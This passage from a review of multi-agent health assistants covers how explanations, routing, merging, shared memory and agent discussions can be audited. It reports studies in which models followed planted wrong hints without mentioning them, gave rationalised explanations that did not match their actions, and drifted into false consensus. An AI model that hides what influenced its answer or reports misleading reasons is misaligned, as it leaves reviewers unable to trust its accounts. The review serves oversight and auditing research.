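The results of Afolabi and colleagues' other main experiment are harder to dismiss. They added a hint to each question, such as "The correct answer is option B". When the hint was wrong, the models chose the suggested answer 74 to 85 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in about half of the cases but followed it about as often as the others.

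A message from another agent could work like such a hint. If the domain expert wrongly tells the coach that the user has insomnia, the coach might accept this and give reasons that make the conclusion look like its own. Afolabi and colleagues did not test messages between agents, and few such messages would state the correct answer so directly. But if the log included the message, the reviewer would see an influence that the coach's explanation might leave out.

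Users are unlikely to notice such problems. Ten lay people and five doctors rated the three models' replies to 30 health questions from an online forum. The doctors saw clear differences between the models, but the lay people gave all three similar ratings.

### When the reasons do not lead to the conclusion

Even when an agent's reasons are visible, its conclusion may not follow from them. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) studied this in poker, where the right decision is easier to calculate than in a conversation about health. The agents had to write down their estimated chance of winning, the chance they needed to break even, the rule they were using and their decision.

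The agents nearly always did what they had decided to do. Claude Haiku 4.5's action contradicted its stated decision only 0.7 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-Reasoner's 1.4 per cent. Problems arose earlier, when the decision did not follow from the stated reasons. In one case, Haiku estimated a 42 per cent chance of winning when it needed only 16.7 per cent. By its own rule it should have raised, but it called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

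Errors like this made up a third of the 653 Haiku mistakes that Wang could classify, but only 8 per cent of DeepSeek's. Nearly all of Haiku's were too cautious. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of its decisions, so at least some of them came from how it used the rule rather than from its arithmetic.

A health agent could make a similar mistake. It might state that a reading above a certain level needs urgent attention, record such a reading, and then recommend waiting a week. The stated rule would not explain the advice, but a reviewer could see the contradiction because the reading, the rule and the advice would all be in the record. This benefit comes from making the agent fill in separate fields, which one agent can do as well as several.

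Wang also found that the measured rate of contradictions depended heavily on the method. A program for extracting decisions from ordinary prose flagged contradictions in 22 to 26 per cent of cases for Haiku and a Gemini model, mostly because it misread the text. An auditor who searches free-text logs automatically could make the same mistake.

Another poker study, *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examined how language models' explanations change as decisions become more complicated. Six models played against one another and against simple programs, and each had to explain its decision before acting. Another language model then compared the explanation with the action and with facts such as the odds. It judged 31 per cent of explanations to be "rationalised" before any shared cards appeared, and 61 to 65 per cent afterwards. The figure was 77 per cent for high-risk actions and 38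 per cent for others.

The label "rationalised" covers contradictions, implausible justifications and explanations that leave out something important, so it does not directly measure what caused the action. The auditing model also became less reliable in the later stages. A fixed set of rules still showed a rise, but a smaller one, from 15 per cent to between 27 and 39 per cent. The rise is worrying for health assistants because reviewers most need good explanations in complicated cases.

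The study doesn't show that splitting an assistant into agents makes explanations less faithful, because the researchers did not vary the number of agents. The players in the study also hid their cards from one another, whereas specialist agents cooperate. Explanations might even become more faithful if dividing the work gave each agent a simpler decision, but nobody has tested this for health assistants.

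### Several explanations or one

Suppose some sleep advice depends on the data science agent, the domain expert and the coach, and each explains its own part. Suppose also that each explanation has a 7 per cent chance of being seriously misleading, roughly the rate Mayne and colleagues found for leading models on much simpler tasks. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one explanation is seriously misleading is 1 − 0.93³, or about 20 per cent.

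If the agents share a model, their errors are probably not independent. In the extreme case, all three explanations would mislead together, and the overall chance would fall back to 7 per cent. But they would then support one another when wrong, so the reviewer could not use one to check another. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about methods that choose the most common answer from several attempts. These attempts often share a hidden assumption, so agreement doesn't show that the evidence supports the reasoning.

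Using different models might help, but two agents that reach the same conclusion have not necessarily confirmed each other's reasons. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, pairs of models gave the same answer 81 per cent of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8 per cent. Some of this variation is not due to differences between models, because when the researchers asked one model the same question repeatedly, its cited concepts overlapped by only about 3 to 14 per cent.

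Several partly faithful explanations are therefore harder to rely on than one equally faithful explanation when a reviewer wants to know why an assistant gave its advice. They are more useful when they contain claims that the reviewer can check independently. If the data science agent writes that the user slept 6.2 hours a night on average, for example, the reviewer can recalculate the figure.

Each message between agents is an input to the next agent, so a reviewer can also change the message and see whether that agent's output changes. This is a better test than reading explanations. TriEx applied a similar test to agents' written profiles of their opponents. Changing one trait, such as how aggressive an opponent seemed, changed the agent's action about a quarter of the time, usually in the expected direction. A reviewer of a health assistant could change "6.2 hours" to "7.8 hours" in the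 message to the coach and run the step several times to see whether the advice changes. The same test works on a single-agent assistant that saves its intermediate results and reads them back at the next step.

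## How the coordinator chooses agents and merges their answers

The coordinator chooses agents and sets their tasks (*routing*), then combines their outputs (*merging*). Specialists make none of these decisions. The coordinator may send a question about sleep to a sleep coach that cannot tell another agent should have received it, or it may drop a specialist's warning from the final reply. A reviewer who checks only the specialists' work will miss both errors.

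### From a request to an agent

In iCARE, the framework that Wiratunga and colleagues designed, a lot happens before any specialist sees a request.

The system first tries to clarify the request using an ontology, a formal map of concepts (such as symptoms, treatments and measurements) and the relations between them. If a user asks "is 140 okay?", the ontology contains several measurements that could have this value, including blood pressure, heart rate and glucose. The system checks the user's earlier readings and, if these don't settle the matter, asks something like "What measurement does 140 refer to?" It then stores the answer in the agents' shared memory. If the request matches none of the purposes the system recognizes, the system labels it "OTHER" and flags it for a person.

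Next, a planner splits the request into steps. In one example, a user asks for their last cholesterol reading, whether they should worry and whether they can start their exercise plan. A language model turns this into two steps. The first looks up the reading and assesses the risk. The second deals with the exercise plan and has to wait for the risk assessment. The model is also prompted to return a confidence score for each step and the words of the request that the step covers. A developer who kept these fields could check whether the steps missed any part of a user's message.

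Finally, the system matches each step to an agent. The ontology lists the agents that can handle each purpose. The choice is automatic if there is only one, and a router chooses if there are several.

### Two kinds of router

Wiratunga and colleagues tried two main kinds of router. One is a language model whose prompt contains a few example requests for each agent. The other, ProtoKNN, compares the new request with an average of each agent's examples. It relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that texts with similar meanings are close together. For each agent a, it calculates

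pₐ = (1/Nₐ) Σ zᵢ

where the zᵢ are the embeddings of that agent's Nₐ example requests. The average, pₐ, is the agent's "prototype". If q is the embedding of the new request, the router chooses

a* = arg minₐ ‖q − pₐ‖

which is the agent whose prototype is nearest to the request.

ProtoKNN can show the grounds for its choice because the choice depends only on the distances. Wiratunga and colleagues give the example of a message reporting that a request matched the reminder agent's prototype "with similarity 0.92". Such a message is faithful to how the choice was made, whereas a language model's account of its own choice may not be. It doesn't explain why the embedding model put two sentences close together, but it can help a developer fix a mistake. If a request went to the wrong agent because the right one had no similar example, the developer can add one.

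To test the routers, the researchers had GPT-5 write vague requests and a clarified version of each, with facts from the ontology attached. The routers then had to choose among nine agents. These are the results with three examples per agent:

| Router | Correct on vague requests | Correct on clarified requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 73.4% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.3% | 89.1% |
| Llama 8B | 60.9% | 73.4% |
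| ProtoKNN, ordinary distance | 43.8% | 64.1% |
| ProtoKNN, Mahalanobis distance | 37.5% | 73.4% |

*Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how widely the examples vary in each direction.*

Wiratunga and colleagues put the relative gain in accuracy from clarification at 20 per cent for the language-model routers, though it ranged from nothing to 28 per cent depending on the model and the number of examples. ProtoKNN was faster than the language models, but even its best version sent more than a quarter of clarified requests to the wrong agent. Developers who want a router whose choices can be explained may therefore have to accept more mistakes, at least with so few examples.

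The experiment was small and artificial. Every score is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests that the experiment used 64 requests, each worth 1.6 percentage points. Three people checked whether the clarified versions were correct, but they agreed barely more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement). Another assessor then reviewed the disputed half of the data with help from ChatGPT.

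A more serious problem is that GPT-5 supplied the missing facts, instead of users answering clarifying questions, and it wrote each clarified version to suit exactly one agent. For example, it turned "My chest feels tight" into a request about tight muscles after push-ups, but a real user might have meant something much more dangerous. The experiment shows that routing is easier once the meaning is clear, but not how often the system would find the right meaning. A reviewer would need both the user's original words and the clarified version, because the router could choose the right agent for the clarified version even if that version misstated what the user meant.

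### Routing errors in other systems

*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* describes a Korean check-up assistant whose routing is easier to audit than letting a language model choose agents freely. A model labels each question with one or more of 29 codes for what the user wants, and a fixed table assigns each code to an agent. A reviewer can look up the table, so only the choice of codes is uncertain. Rules also add a code when the model misses an obvious cue in the question.

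The test used 120 questions that each combined several requests, and this router chose exactly the right set of agents for 113 of them (94.2 per cent). The test left out hospital searches and questions that the assistant should refuse. Even with this routing accuracy, the main automatic judge found a critical failure, such as an invented number, in 16 of the 120 answers.

Routing was less accurate in a system with more options. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, built an assistant that helps people decide how urgently they need care. One agent picks one of 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association, and another interprets the patient's answers to its questions. In tests with synthetic patients, the first agent picked the right flowchart 84.7 per cent of the time, while the second handled 99.1 per cent of answers acceptably.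 A patient on the wrong flowchart would therefore still get careful questions, and the log would show that the assistant had followed the flowchart correctly. Patients who mentioned related symptoms together, such as chest pain and shortness of breath, were a common source of confusion. The right flowchart was among the three closest matches 95.3 per cent of the time, so Liu and colleagues expect a real system to show patients the alternatives too.

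A larger team of specialists may make routing harder. In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (2026), a study of business software, the share of requests routed fully correctly fell from 39 to 17 per cent as the number of available agents grew. The largest source of error was general-purpose agents receiving requests meant for specialists.

A coordinator can record its choices better than the one in Google's Personal Health Agent, whose prompt forbids explanations. *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for clinicians in which seven agents each look for one warning sign of a dangerous headache. The coordinator has to list the agents it chooses, give a reason in at most 30 words and quote the evidence from the patient's notes. The reason may not reflect how the coordinator actually chose,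 but a clinician can check the quotes and see which agents it left out.

The coordinator still makes mistakes, especially when it runs on a small model. In one example, the notes contained signs of temporal arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness, but the coordinator didn't call the agent that checks for it. Wu and colleagues added a function that looks for agents the coordinator missed and runs them.

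### A sound answer to the wrong question

Suppose a user writes, "I keep waking up at three, out of breath, and I'm tired all day. How can I sleep better?" The coordinator treats this as a request for sleep coaching and sends the coach the message "User wakes at 3 a.m. and is tired during the day. Suggest ways to improve sleep." The coach recommends a regular bedtime, less caffeine and a cooler bedroom.

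This is sound advice for the request the coach received. But waking up breathless can be a sign of heart failure, asthma or sleep apnoea, so the assistant should have asked about the breathlessness and perhaps told the user to seek medical help. The answer is unsafe even though no specialist made a mistake in its own task.

A reviewer who traced the answer back to the agent that wrote it would reach the coach, whose record looks fine. The reviewer can find the error only by comparing the user's message with the coordinator's, which leaves out the breathlessness. The coach would also pass if tested separately.

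The diagnosis of the failure would be different if the coordinator had forwarded the user's exact words. The sleep coach could then have noticed the symptom, and the developers would have to decide whether a sleep coach should check for warning signs. If every specialist checks for them, a routing error is less dangerous, but responsibility is harder to assign because several agents have the same duty.

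Assistants tend to miss symptoms in this kind of situation. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tested health agents on conversations with patients and found that 32 to 88 per cent of their conversations met its standard for triage, the judgement of how urgently someone needs care. Agents were most likely to act without asking about symptoms when the patient requested something that didn't sound medical, such as a repeat prescription. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), the best response to a vague symptom may be a few targeted questions with brief safety advice.

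One remedy is to check for emergencies before routing. In *MAGR-TCM* (Lv, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese assistant for gynaecological problems, the first agent looks for terms such as "massive hemorrhage". If it finds one, the system stops all other work and tells the user to get urgent care. This rule is easy to audit, but it can miss a symptom that the user describes in other words, such as "I have to sit up to get air".

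*OrchestraBench* (2026), which is not about health, compared a router that relied on surface cues with a language model. The router was right in all 16 cases where the cues matched the meaning of the request and in none of the 10 where they were missing or misleading. The language model got all 26 right. The researchers chose the 10 cases to be as hard as possible for the simpler router, so the result doesn't show how often such a router would fail in practice. A health assistant could use both methods, with a fixed list for obvious emergencies and a model for the rest.

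The best evidence that routing records matter comes from *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026), which used simulated patients to test three health chatbots already in use on WhatsApp. One of them, a diabetes and lifestyle coach for women in Kenya, sometimes failed to escalate an emergency. *SIM-UT* traced several of these failures to the routing rules around the language model. The failures had first looked like poor judgement by the model, but changing its prompt had not fixed them.

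In one conversation, the chatbot correctly raised a concern about high blood pressure after childbirth. The user replied politely, and the session ended because a rule closed conversations after words such as "thanks". Another rule sent users back to the main menu after the system had requested a review by a clinician. When a user then mentioned "voices telling me to harm the baby", the message went to the menu instead of the chatbot or a person. The routing criteria also no longer matched the prompt. The emergency route listed no warning signs for pregnancy, so some emergencies went to a less urgent route.

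Mittal and colleagues conclude that routing failures and model failures look the same in a transcript, and that telling them apart requires a record of the routing actions. The Kenyan coach was one chatbot with routing rules around it, so single-agent assistants can also have routing errors and need the same records.

### What merging hides

The Korean assistant can change an agent's text several times before the user sees it. A program first puts the agents' outputs in a fixed order, usually the user's own results, then explanations, then recommendations. A language model then rewrites the whole text to remove repetition, settle conflicts in favour of the user's medical record, and remove or soften medical recommendations that it considers unsupported. Finally, another program softens statements that are too definite and deletes sentences whose figures don't match the record for the year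 they mention.

iCARE's design also has several layers. A model turns the agents' outputs into a reply with the help of a template, another component adapts it to the user, and a final check can remove claims or send the draft back for correction.

These steps can make an answer safer, but they make it harder to trace each part of the answer to its source. In the breathlessness example, the coordinator might also have called a medical expert agent, which wrote, "Waking up breathless needs a medical assessment this week." After merging, the user might read, "If this continues, you could mention it to your doctor", between two tips about bedtime. The merging step kept the expert agent's advice to see a doctor but removed the urgency. Neither the user nor a clinician could tell this from the reply, because it is a single paragraph in one voice.

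A reviewer who has the expert agent's draft can compare it with the reply. The comparison is harder for long answers, because a merged sentence may combine several drafts and share few words with any of them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' work, concludes that matching words is not enough once agents have paraphrased or summarised their evidence. Tracing claims through such changes remains an open problem.

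Such tracing could locate the source of an error in the Korean test results, where four of the multi-agent answers got the direction of a trend wrong, for example by describing a falling value as rising. The data analysis agent could have made this mistake, but so could the merging model, which often condenses several years of results into one sentence about the trend. A developer would have to compare the text before and after merging to find out which one did.

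### Marking each agent's text

Sometimes a reviewer has the final answer but not the agents' drafts, for example when a user has copied the answer into an email to their doctor. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to identify the agents from the text alone. The method, Implicit Execution Tracing, gives each agent a secret key that leaves a statistical mark in whatever the agent writes.

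A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more likely to be chosen. The method adjusts these scores slightly, in a pattern that depends on the agent's key and the preceding text. With the coach's key, for example, "regular" might become a little more likely than "fixed". One word choice is not enough to identify the agent, but over many tokens the coach's text will fit the coach's key better than it fits any other agent's key.

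An auditor who has all the keys can then test the finished text. For each token j and each agent a, the auditor calculates a score xⱼ(a) for how well the token fits the agent's pattern, and averages the scores over a window of w tokens:

f(t, a) = (1/w) Σ xⱼ(a), for j from t to t + w − 1

The agent with the highest average is the likely author of that stretch of text. To find where one agent's text ends and another's begins, the auditor looks for changes in how far the leading agent is ahead.

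Nian and colleagues tested this on texts from teams of four to six agents, with a window of 64 tokens. The method identified the right agent for 82 to 87 per cent of tokens. Two existing watermarking methods that the researchers adapted to the task were right for 74 to 84 per cent, and language models that guessed from the text were right for at most 33 per cent. The marks did not significantly change the agents' accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems.

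The marks can also help recover information missing from a log. When the researchers removed the agents' names from records of failed runs, a model asked to identify the agent responsible for the failure was right at most 4 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 22 to 24 per cent with names recovered from the marks, compared with 35 to 54 per cent with the original names.

These results don't show that the method would work on a health assistant's merged reply. The test texts were the agents' own words, joined end to end. A coordinator that rewrites the agents' drafts generates every token itself, so the reply would carry the coordinator's mark or none. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that heavy rewriting wears the marks away. Even translating a text into Chinese and back reduced the accuracy for tokens by 5.3 per cent, and replacing a tenth of its segments with unmarked text reduced it by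 5.6 per cent.

A medical warning may also be much shorter than 64 tokens, so its mark could be lost among the marks of the surrounding sentences. Developers can use the method only if they can adjust the model's scores as it generates text, which companies that sell access to their models may not allow.

Even perfect marks would show only which agent wrote the words that remain. They can't show what information an agent had or why the coordinator kept one passage and dropped another, and a deleted warning leaves no tokens to test. In the original breathlessness example, the marks would correctly identify the coach as the author of the sleep advice but wouldn't reveal the coordinator's mistake, because the coordinator wrote none of that advice.

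Another approach is to make the system cite its sources as it writes. *TRACER* (2026) requires an agent to attach at least one source to every sentence, with an exact quotation from a tool's output and a label for how the sentence relates to it, such as "Compression" or "Inference". A program can check that the quotation appears in the output. A coordinator could cite its specialists' drafts in the same way, so that the sentence "you could mention it to your doctor" would appear with a quotation of the expert agent's stronger warning.

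This would expose a softened warning but not a deleted one, because a deleted sentence leaves nothing to attach a source to. To catch deletions, the coordinator would have to record whether it kept, changed or dropped each recommendation in the drafts. If a fixed rule removes a sentence, as in the last stage of the Korean assistant, the program can log the rule. If a language model removes it, the program can log the deletion, but any reason the model gives is open to the same doubts as its other explanations.

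## Shared memory and the loss of a claim's source

A user who tells a health assistant on Monday that they work night shifts will expect it to remember this on Thursday, whichever agent replies. Without shared memory, a coaching agent might repeat a question the user had already answered, or recommend a run the day after another agent recorded a knee injury. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in health agents, describes memory as essential for maintaining patients' profiles, medication histories and safety constraints. But when one agent passes information to another, the record of where it came from can be lost.

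### How agents share information

The simplest way for agents to share memory is a common transcript that every agent reads in full. It preserves the original wording, and a reviewer can see which agent wrote each message. But it grows with every turn, and most of it is irrelevant to any one agent.

Many developers have a model summarize the agents' messages. These summaries can improve answers. *MeDxAgent* (2026) describes a four-agent system for medical diagnosis in which removing the agent that writes summaries reduced accuracy more than removing any other. However, a summary can combine several messages without recording which agent contributed what.

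A persistent memory keeps information between sessions. In the iCARE framework from Wiratunga and colleagues, all the agents use a short-term memory for the current conversation and a long-term memory made up of summaries. The long-term memory separates events from general knowledge and procedures. Events are dated, so the assistant can answer a question about cholesterol with "It was 3.9 mmol/L on 25 Jun 2025." A reviewer can see from the date how old the reading is, but not which agent recorded it or where that agent found it.

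Agents can also retrieve the original records, such as a table of sleep data, whenever they need them. This keeps the information closest to its source, provided the log includes both the query and the result.

### A wrong average

A fictional example shows how a small error can become hard to trace. On Monday 9 March, a user asks how they slept last week. They averaged 7.1 hours a night from 2 to 8 March, but the data science agent's code selects the week before that, when the user had flu and averaged 5.2 hours. On 16 March, the user asks for help with low energy, and the coach bases a plan on the incorrect 5.2-hour figure.

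| Date | Step | Content of the log entry |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Coordinator's request | "Find the user's average sleep for 2–8 March." |
| 9 March | Data science agent's plan | "Average the sleep duration for 2–8 March." |
| 9 March | Data science agent's code | Selects the nights from 23 February to 1 March |
| 9 March | Result of the code | 5.2 |
| 9 March | Data science agent's message | "The user averaged 5.2 hours a night last week." |
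| 9 March | New memory entry | "User sleeps 5.2 hours a night." |
| 16 March | Coach's input from memory | "User sleeps 5.2 hours a night." |
| 16 March | Coach's reply | "You're only getting about five hours, so try going to bed two hours earlier." |

The reviewer needs the entry with the code, because only that entry contains the wrong dates. Recalculating the average from the user's sleep records would show that 5.2 is wrong, but not why.

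That entry is hard to find. A reviewer handling a complaint about the plan starts with the log for 16 March, where nothing looks wrong because the coach's advice fits the figure it received. The memory entry has no dates, author or link to the calculation, so the reviewer has to search earlier sessions for "5.2". This search would fail if a later summary had replaced the figure with "User is a short sleeper."

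The memory entry also describes how the user sleeps in general, although the data science agent described only one week. This generalization would be misleading even if the dates were right.

A more useful entry would be "Average sleep 5.2 hours, 23 February to 1 March, data science agent, run 118." The coach could then see that the figure was two weeks old, and a reviewer could go straight to the code. The dates would have to come from the code. If the system took them from the agent's message, which contains only "last week", it would record 2–8 March and make the error harder to find.

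A single-agent assistant that saves a bare figure has the same problem in its next session. It has an advantage within one session, because the code and its dates may still be in the model's context when it writes the advice, while the coach in a multi-agent assistant may see only the data science agent's message.

*MedCache* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing ways of giving models access to real patients' long hospital records. Outdated information was the most common cause of error in seven of them. For example, when asked for a patient's most recent result on a blood-clotting test, three systems gave 102.8 seconds, a correct result from earlier in the same hospital stay, instead of 38.6 seconds.

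### How claims change between agents

In the example, the figure itself survives every step. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) tested how often claims survive when agents pass them on. The claims came from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted them.

Each claim went through five agents in a row. Every agent was a new call to a small open model, which had to write "a concise verified summary for the next agent" without new evidence to check the claim against. Some pipelines used one model for all five stages, and another used five different models in a fixed order.

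Cao and Dou ran two versions of each pipeline. In the text-only version, an agent saw only what the previous agent had written. In the other, it also received the claim's source, evidence and history, and a label for whether evidence supported the claim. The agent had to return these fields with the claim.

A separate model then compared each output with the original claim and counted them as equivalent if each implied the other. The researchers also measured "unsupported detail accretion":

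UDAᵢ = (unsupported factual statements in Cᵢ) / (all factual statements in Cᵢ)

where Cᵢ is the text after agent i, and the denominator is 1 if the text contains no factual statements. If an agent changes "The film came out in 2002" to "The film came out in 2002 and won three awards", and no evidence mentions awards, the UDA is 0.5.

These are the results after the fifth agent:

| Pipeline | Equivalent to the original | Contradicts the original | UDA |
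|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, text only | 62.67% | 11.37% | 0.311 |
| Same model, with source and support status | 96.95% | 1.57% | 0.021 |
| Different models, text only | 31.33% | 20.67% | 0.590 |
| Different models, with source and support status | 95.73% | 2.07% | 0.029 |

In the same-model pipelines, most of the change happened at the first step. After one agent, only 74.73 per cent of the text-only outputs were still equivalent to the original. A single rewrite, such as turning a message into a memory entry, may be enough to alter a claim. In the pipeline with different models, the share of equivalent outputs fell most at the fourth agent, Mistral 7B, from 79.27 to 41.60 per cent. The order of the models never changed, so the fall could be due to Mistral or to its position.

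The method does not verify claims or stop false ones. In the sleep example, it would help the figure of 5.2 hours reach the coach unchanged and with its source, but the figure would still be wrong. The source would help someone find the calculation afterwards.

The models also made errors in the source information. In the same-model pipelines, 91.45 per cent of the final outputs had all the fields right, compared with only 64.60 per cent for Mistral in the mixed pipeline. Developers could avoid these errors by having ordinary software, rather than the models, carry the fields.

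A health assistant would probably benefit less than these results suggest. A form with a field for the claim encourages a model to copy the claim, and Cao and Dou did not test the form separately from the source information. Copying was also the ideal behaviour in their task, whereas a health coach has to turn a sleep average into advice. Their models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models might change claims less even without the form or source information.

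### Storing and correcting facts

Some memory systems already store the source of each fact. *PIA* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a consumer health agent. Each record includes a quotation from the source, the time of the event and the time the user mentioned it. If a user writes "three days ago I weighed 80 kg", the model copies the words "three days ago" and a program works out the date. This prevents the model from guessing dates, though it would not catch an error in another agent's analysis code.

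PIA also writes short descriptions of the user, for example of their physical condition. An earlier version rejected any claim in these descriptions that it could not trace to a record. The developers dropped this check after finding that the wording of the questions they gave the model mattered more for the descriptions' quality. Each description still comes with a list of the memories it is based on, but a reviewer can't tell from the list which memory supports which sentence.

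A claim can mislead even when its source is fully recorded. In a PIA pilot with synthetic data, the user reported on nine nights of sleep, and eight were bad. Yoon and colleagues warn that people tend to mention their sleep when it goes wrong, so an average of their reports mostly describes bad nights. A reviewer could trace every report to the user's own words without noticing the nights the user never mentioned.

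Links between memory entries can also survive storage. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) call it "provenance collapse" when nobody can trace a memory to its origin. They tested their own memory service, MemClaw, with 50 chains of four entries, each entry after the first containing the previous one's ID. A program that started from the last entry rebuilt all 50 chains and found the right author at every step. But the test program supplied the IDs, so the result shows that the service preserves links and leaves open whether agents would record the right ones.

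If someone discovers the error in the sleep example and adds the entry "User sleeps 7.1 hours a night," a duplicate filter might reject it because its text is almost the same as the wrong entry's. Margalit and colleagues found this problem in MemClaw when they wrote pairs of contradictory facts to it. The filter rejected 206 of the 400 entries before the service could check them for contradictions, partly because the test entries were so similar. When both entries in a pair got through, the service marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases.

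Even a successful correction would leave the coach's bedtime plan in memory. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, propose a system that records which entries depend on which. When new evidence replaces a fact, such as the figure of 5.2 hours, the system marks the old fact as superseded. It then flags conclusions that rest on that fact for checking, and keeps decisions based on those conclusions only as history. In the example, it would flag the conclusion that the user sleeps too little and keep the bedtime plan as history. It deletes none of these entries, so a reviewer could still see what the coach relied on.

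The evidence that updating dependent entries improves answers is weak. On a test with 300 questions, switching off these updates increased the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also gave the system the dependencies between the existing entries. An assistant in real use would have to work these out from text, a problem the researchers leave for future research.

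### What provenance systems record and what they lack

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* explains why even a good log leaves gaps by distinguishing links according to how a system obtains them. Software can log that the coach received the memory entry and then wrote the plan. The coach's statement that it relied on the entry is weaker evidence, and showing whether the plan depended on the entry usually requires a rerun with the entry changed. No log can show whether the entry justifies the plan, because that is a matter of judgement.

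More detailed logging is therefore not enough to answer the last two questions. For an agent that auditors must be able to check, the survey recommends logging each step and using the remaining budget to make runs replayable and to set up a consistent procedure for judging whether evidence supports a claim.

The survey also compares existing memory systems, all of which at least partly track what agents write and retrieve. None fully handles conflicts between entries or fully checks entries against evidence. The survey also found no descriptions of systems that protect their traces against tampering. Such protection matters when the company that runs a health assistant also keeps the log that an outside auditor has to trust.

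None of the 25 benchmark entries in the survey's catalogue tests the whole chain, from evidence and tool results through memory and intermediate claims to the final answer and the repair of errors. Neither of the two memory benchmarks tests whether someone can trace a memory entry to its source. A developer could therefore show that an assistant remembers facts well without showing that a reviewer could trace the coach's plan back to the faulty code. The survey covers 71 works found by following citations from 15 starting points, so it may have missed a suitable benchmark.

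### The cost of sharing less

If each agent could read only its own memory, a reviewer could rule out more causes of a bad answer, and errors would have fewer ways to spread. *Always-On Agents* (2026), another survey, describes "memory contagion", in which bias in stored records affects later agents that use the same memory. But restricting access may leave an agent without information it needs.

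Chan and colleagues measured this drawback with 188 multiple-choice questions about the hospital records of 91 patients. They varied which memories the agents could read and kept the other settings fixed. In the three arrangements below, all the specialist agents worked on each question and a coordinator combined their answers.

| Memory | All questions | Finding a fact | Combining facts over time | Combining specialties |
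|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all agents | 91.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% | 95.0% |
| Divided by specialty, no access to other parts | 76.6% | 72.0% | 63.0% | 93.3% |
| Divided by specialty, with access to other parts | 91.5% | 92.7% | 87.0% | 93.3% |

Strict separation reduced accuracy by about 14 percentage points. Almost all of the loss came from questions about a patient's history, because the relevant fact could be in a memory that the agent was unable to read. Allowing access across the divisions removed the loss. (The difference between 91.0 and 91.5 per cent is a single question.)

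Chan and colleagues then built MedCache, a system in which the specialties' memories overlap. For example, potassium results appear in both the kidney and the heart specialist's memory. Each fact keeps the same identifier in every memory, so a reviewer can tell when two agents relied on the same result. This suggests that developers can preserve sources without isolating the agents, although a reviewer can rule out fewer possible causes when memories overlap. The study measured only how well the systems answered, not how easily anyone could trace the answers.

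Restrictions can have drawbacks outside health too. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, tested a shared memory with permissions on 2,700 synthetic tasks from office work, software engineering and research. The agents had to decide whether to allow an action, block it or take a more cautious step. When the researchers removed the permission check, the share of exactly correct decisions rose from 72.70 to 78.63 per cent, but every recorded attempt to read a forbidden record succeeded. On tasks without a security problem, the share was 90.22 per cent with the check and 89.44 without, so the check lowered accuracy only on tasks that involved private, withdrawn or unreliable information or a risky action.

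A health assistant could face this choice if a user shared their mental health notes with only one of its agents. The notes might help the sleep coach give better advice, but the user has not agreed to let the coach read them. In MAP-Graph, the first agent could not avoid this restriction by writing a summary for the coach, because a summary inherits the restrictions of the records it is based on.

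## Discussion between agents and false agreement

In Google's Personal Health Agent, specialist agents divide the work. One calculates a sleep average, and another turns it into advice. Many medical systems instead give several agents the same question and have them discuss it until they reach a joint answer. This design is based on hospital meetings where doctors from different specialties decide on a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

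### How agents hold a consultation

MedAgents is a typical design. Suppose the question is whether a brain scan shows enlarged ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. One agent chooses the specialties, perhaps radiology, cardiology and internal medicine. An agent for each specialty then writes an analysis and an answer. A coordinator combines these into a report, which the specialists review. If any of them objects, they start another round. Once they all agree or reach the limit on rounds, a decision-making agent gives the final answer.

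Agreement between agents that share a base model is weaker evidence that an answer is right than agreement between hospital doctors, who have separate training and can each examine the patient. The agents are not independent in this way, and after the first round they have also read one another's views. Readers can easily miss this difference because the transcript resembles the minutes of a real meeting, with named specialists, their reasons, perhaps an objection, and a conclusion that everyone accepts. They may then too readily accept the transcript as both an explanation of the answer and evidence that it is right.

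*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "false consensus" for agents that agree on a wrong conclusion and reinforce it. Agents that share a model may make the same mistake from the start. Agents may also start with different answers and drift towards the apparent majority, because developers train models to be agreeable. A log can expose this drift because it contains the original disagreement, but if all the agents made the same mistake at the start, there is no disagreement in the log.

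### An audit of 14,400 cases

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined how such discussions go wrong. Their audit method, MedAgentAudit, covers MedAgents and five other designs:

- ColaCare also has specialists review a coordinator's report.
- MAC has agents without specialties debate until a supervisor decides that they agree.
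- HealthcareAgent has one agent analyse the case and three others check for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors.
- MDAgents chooses a larger or smaller team depending on how hard the question is.
- ReConcile has no coordinator. Agents read one another's answers, revise their own and vote, and confident votes count for more.

The researchers collected 3,600 logs to find out what kinds of failure occur. They used GPT-5.2 to look for faults in 720 of them, and two clinical experts sorted its findings into ten types. Two experts then read 360 other logs and found no faults of any other type.

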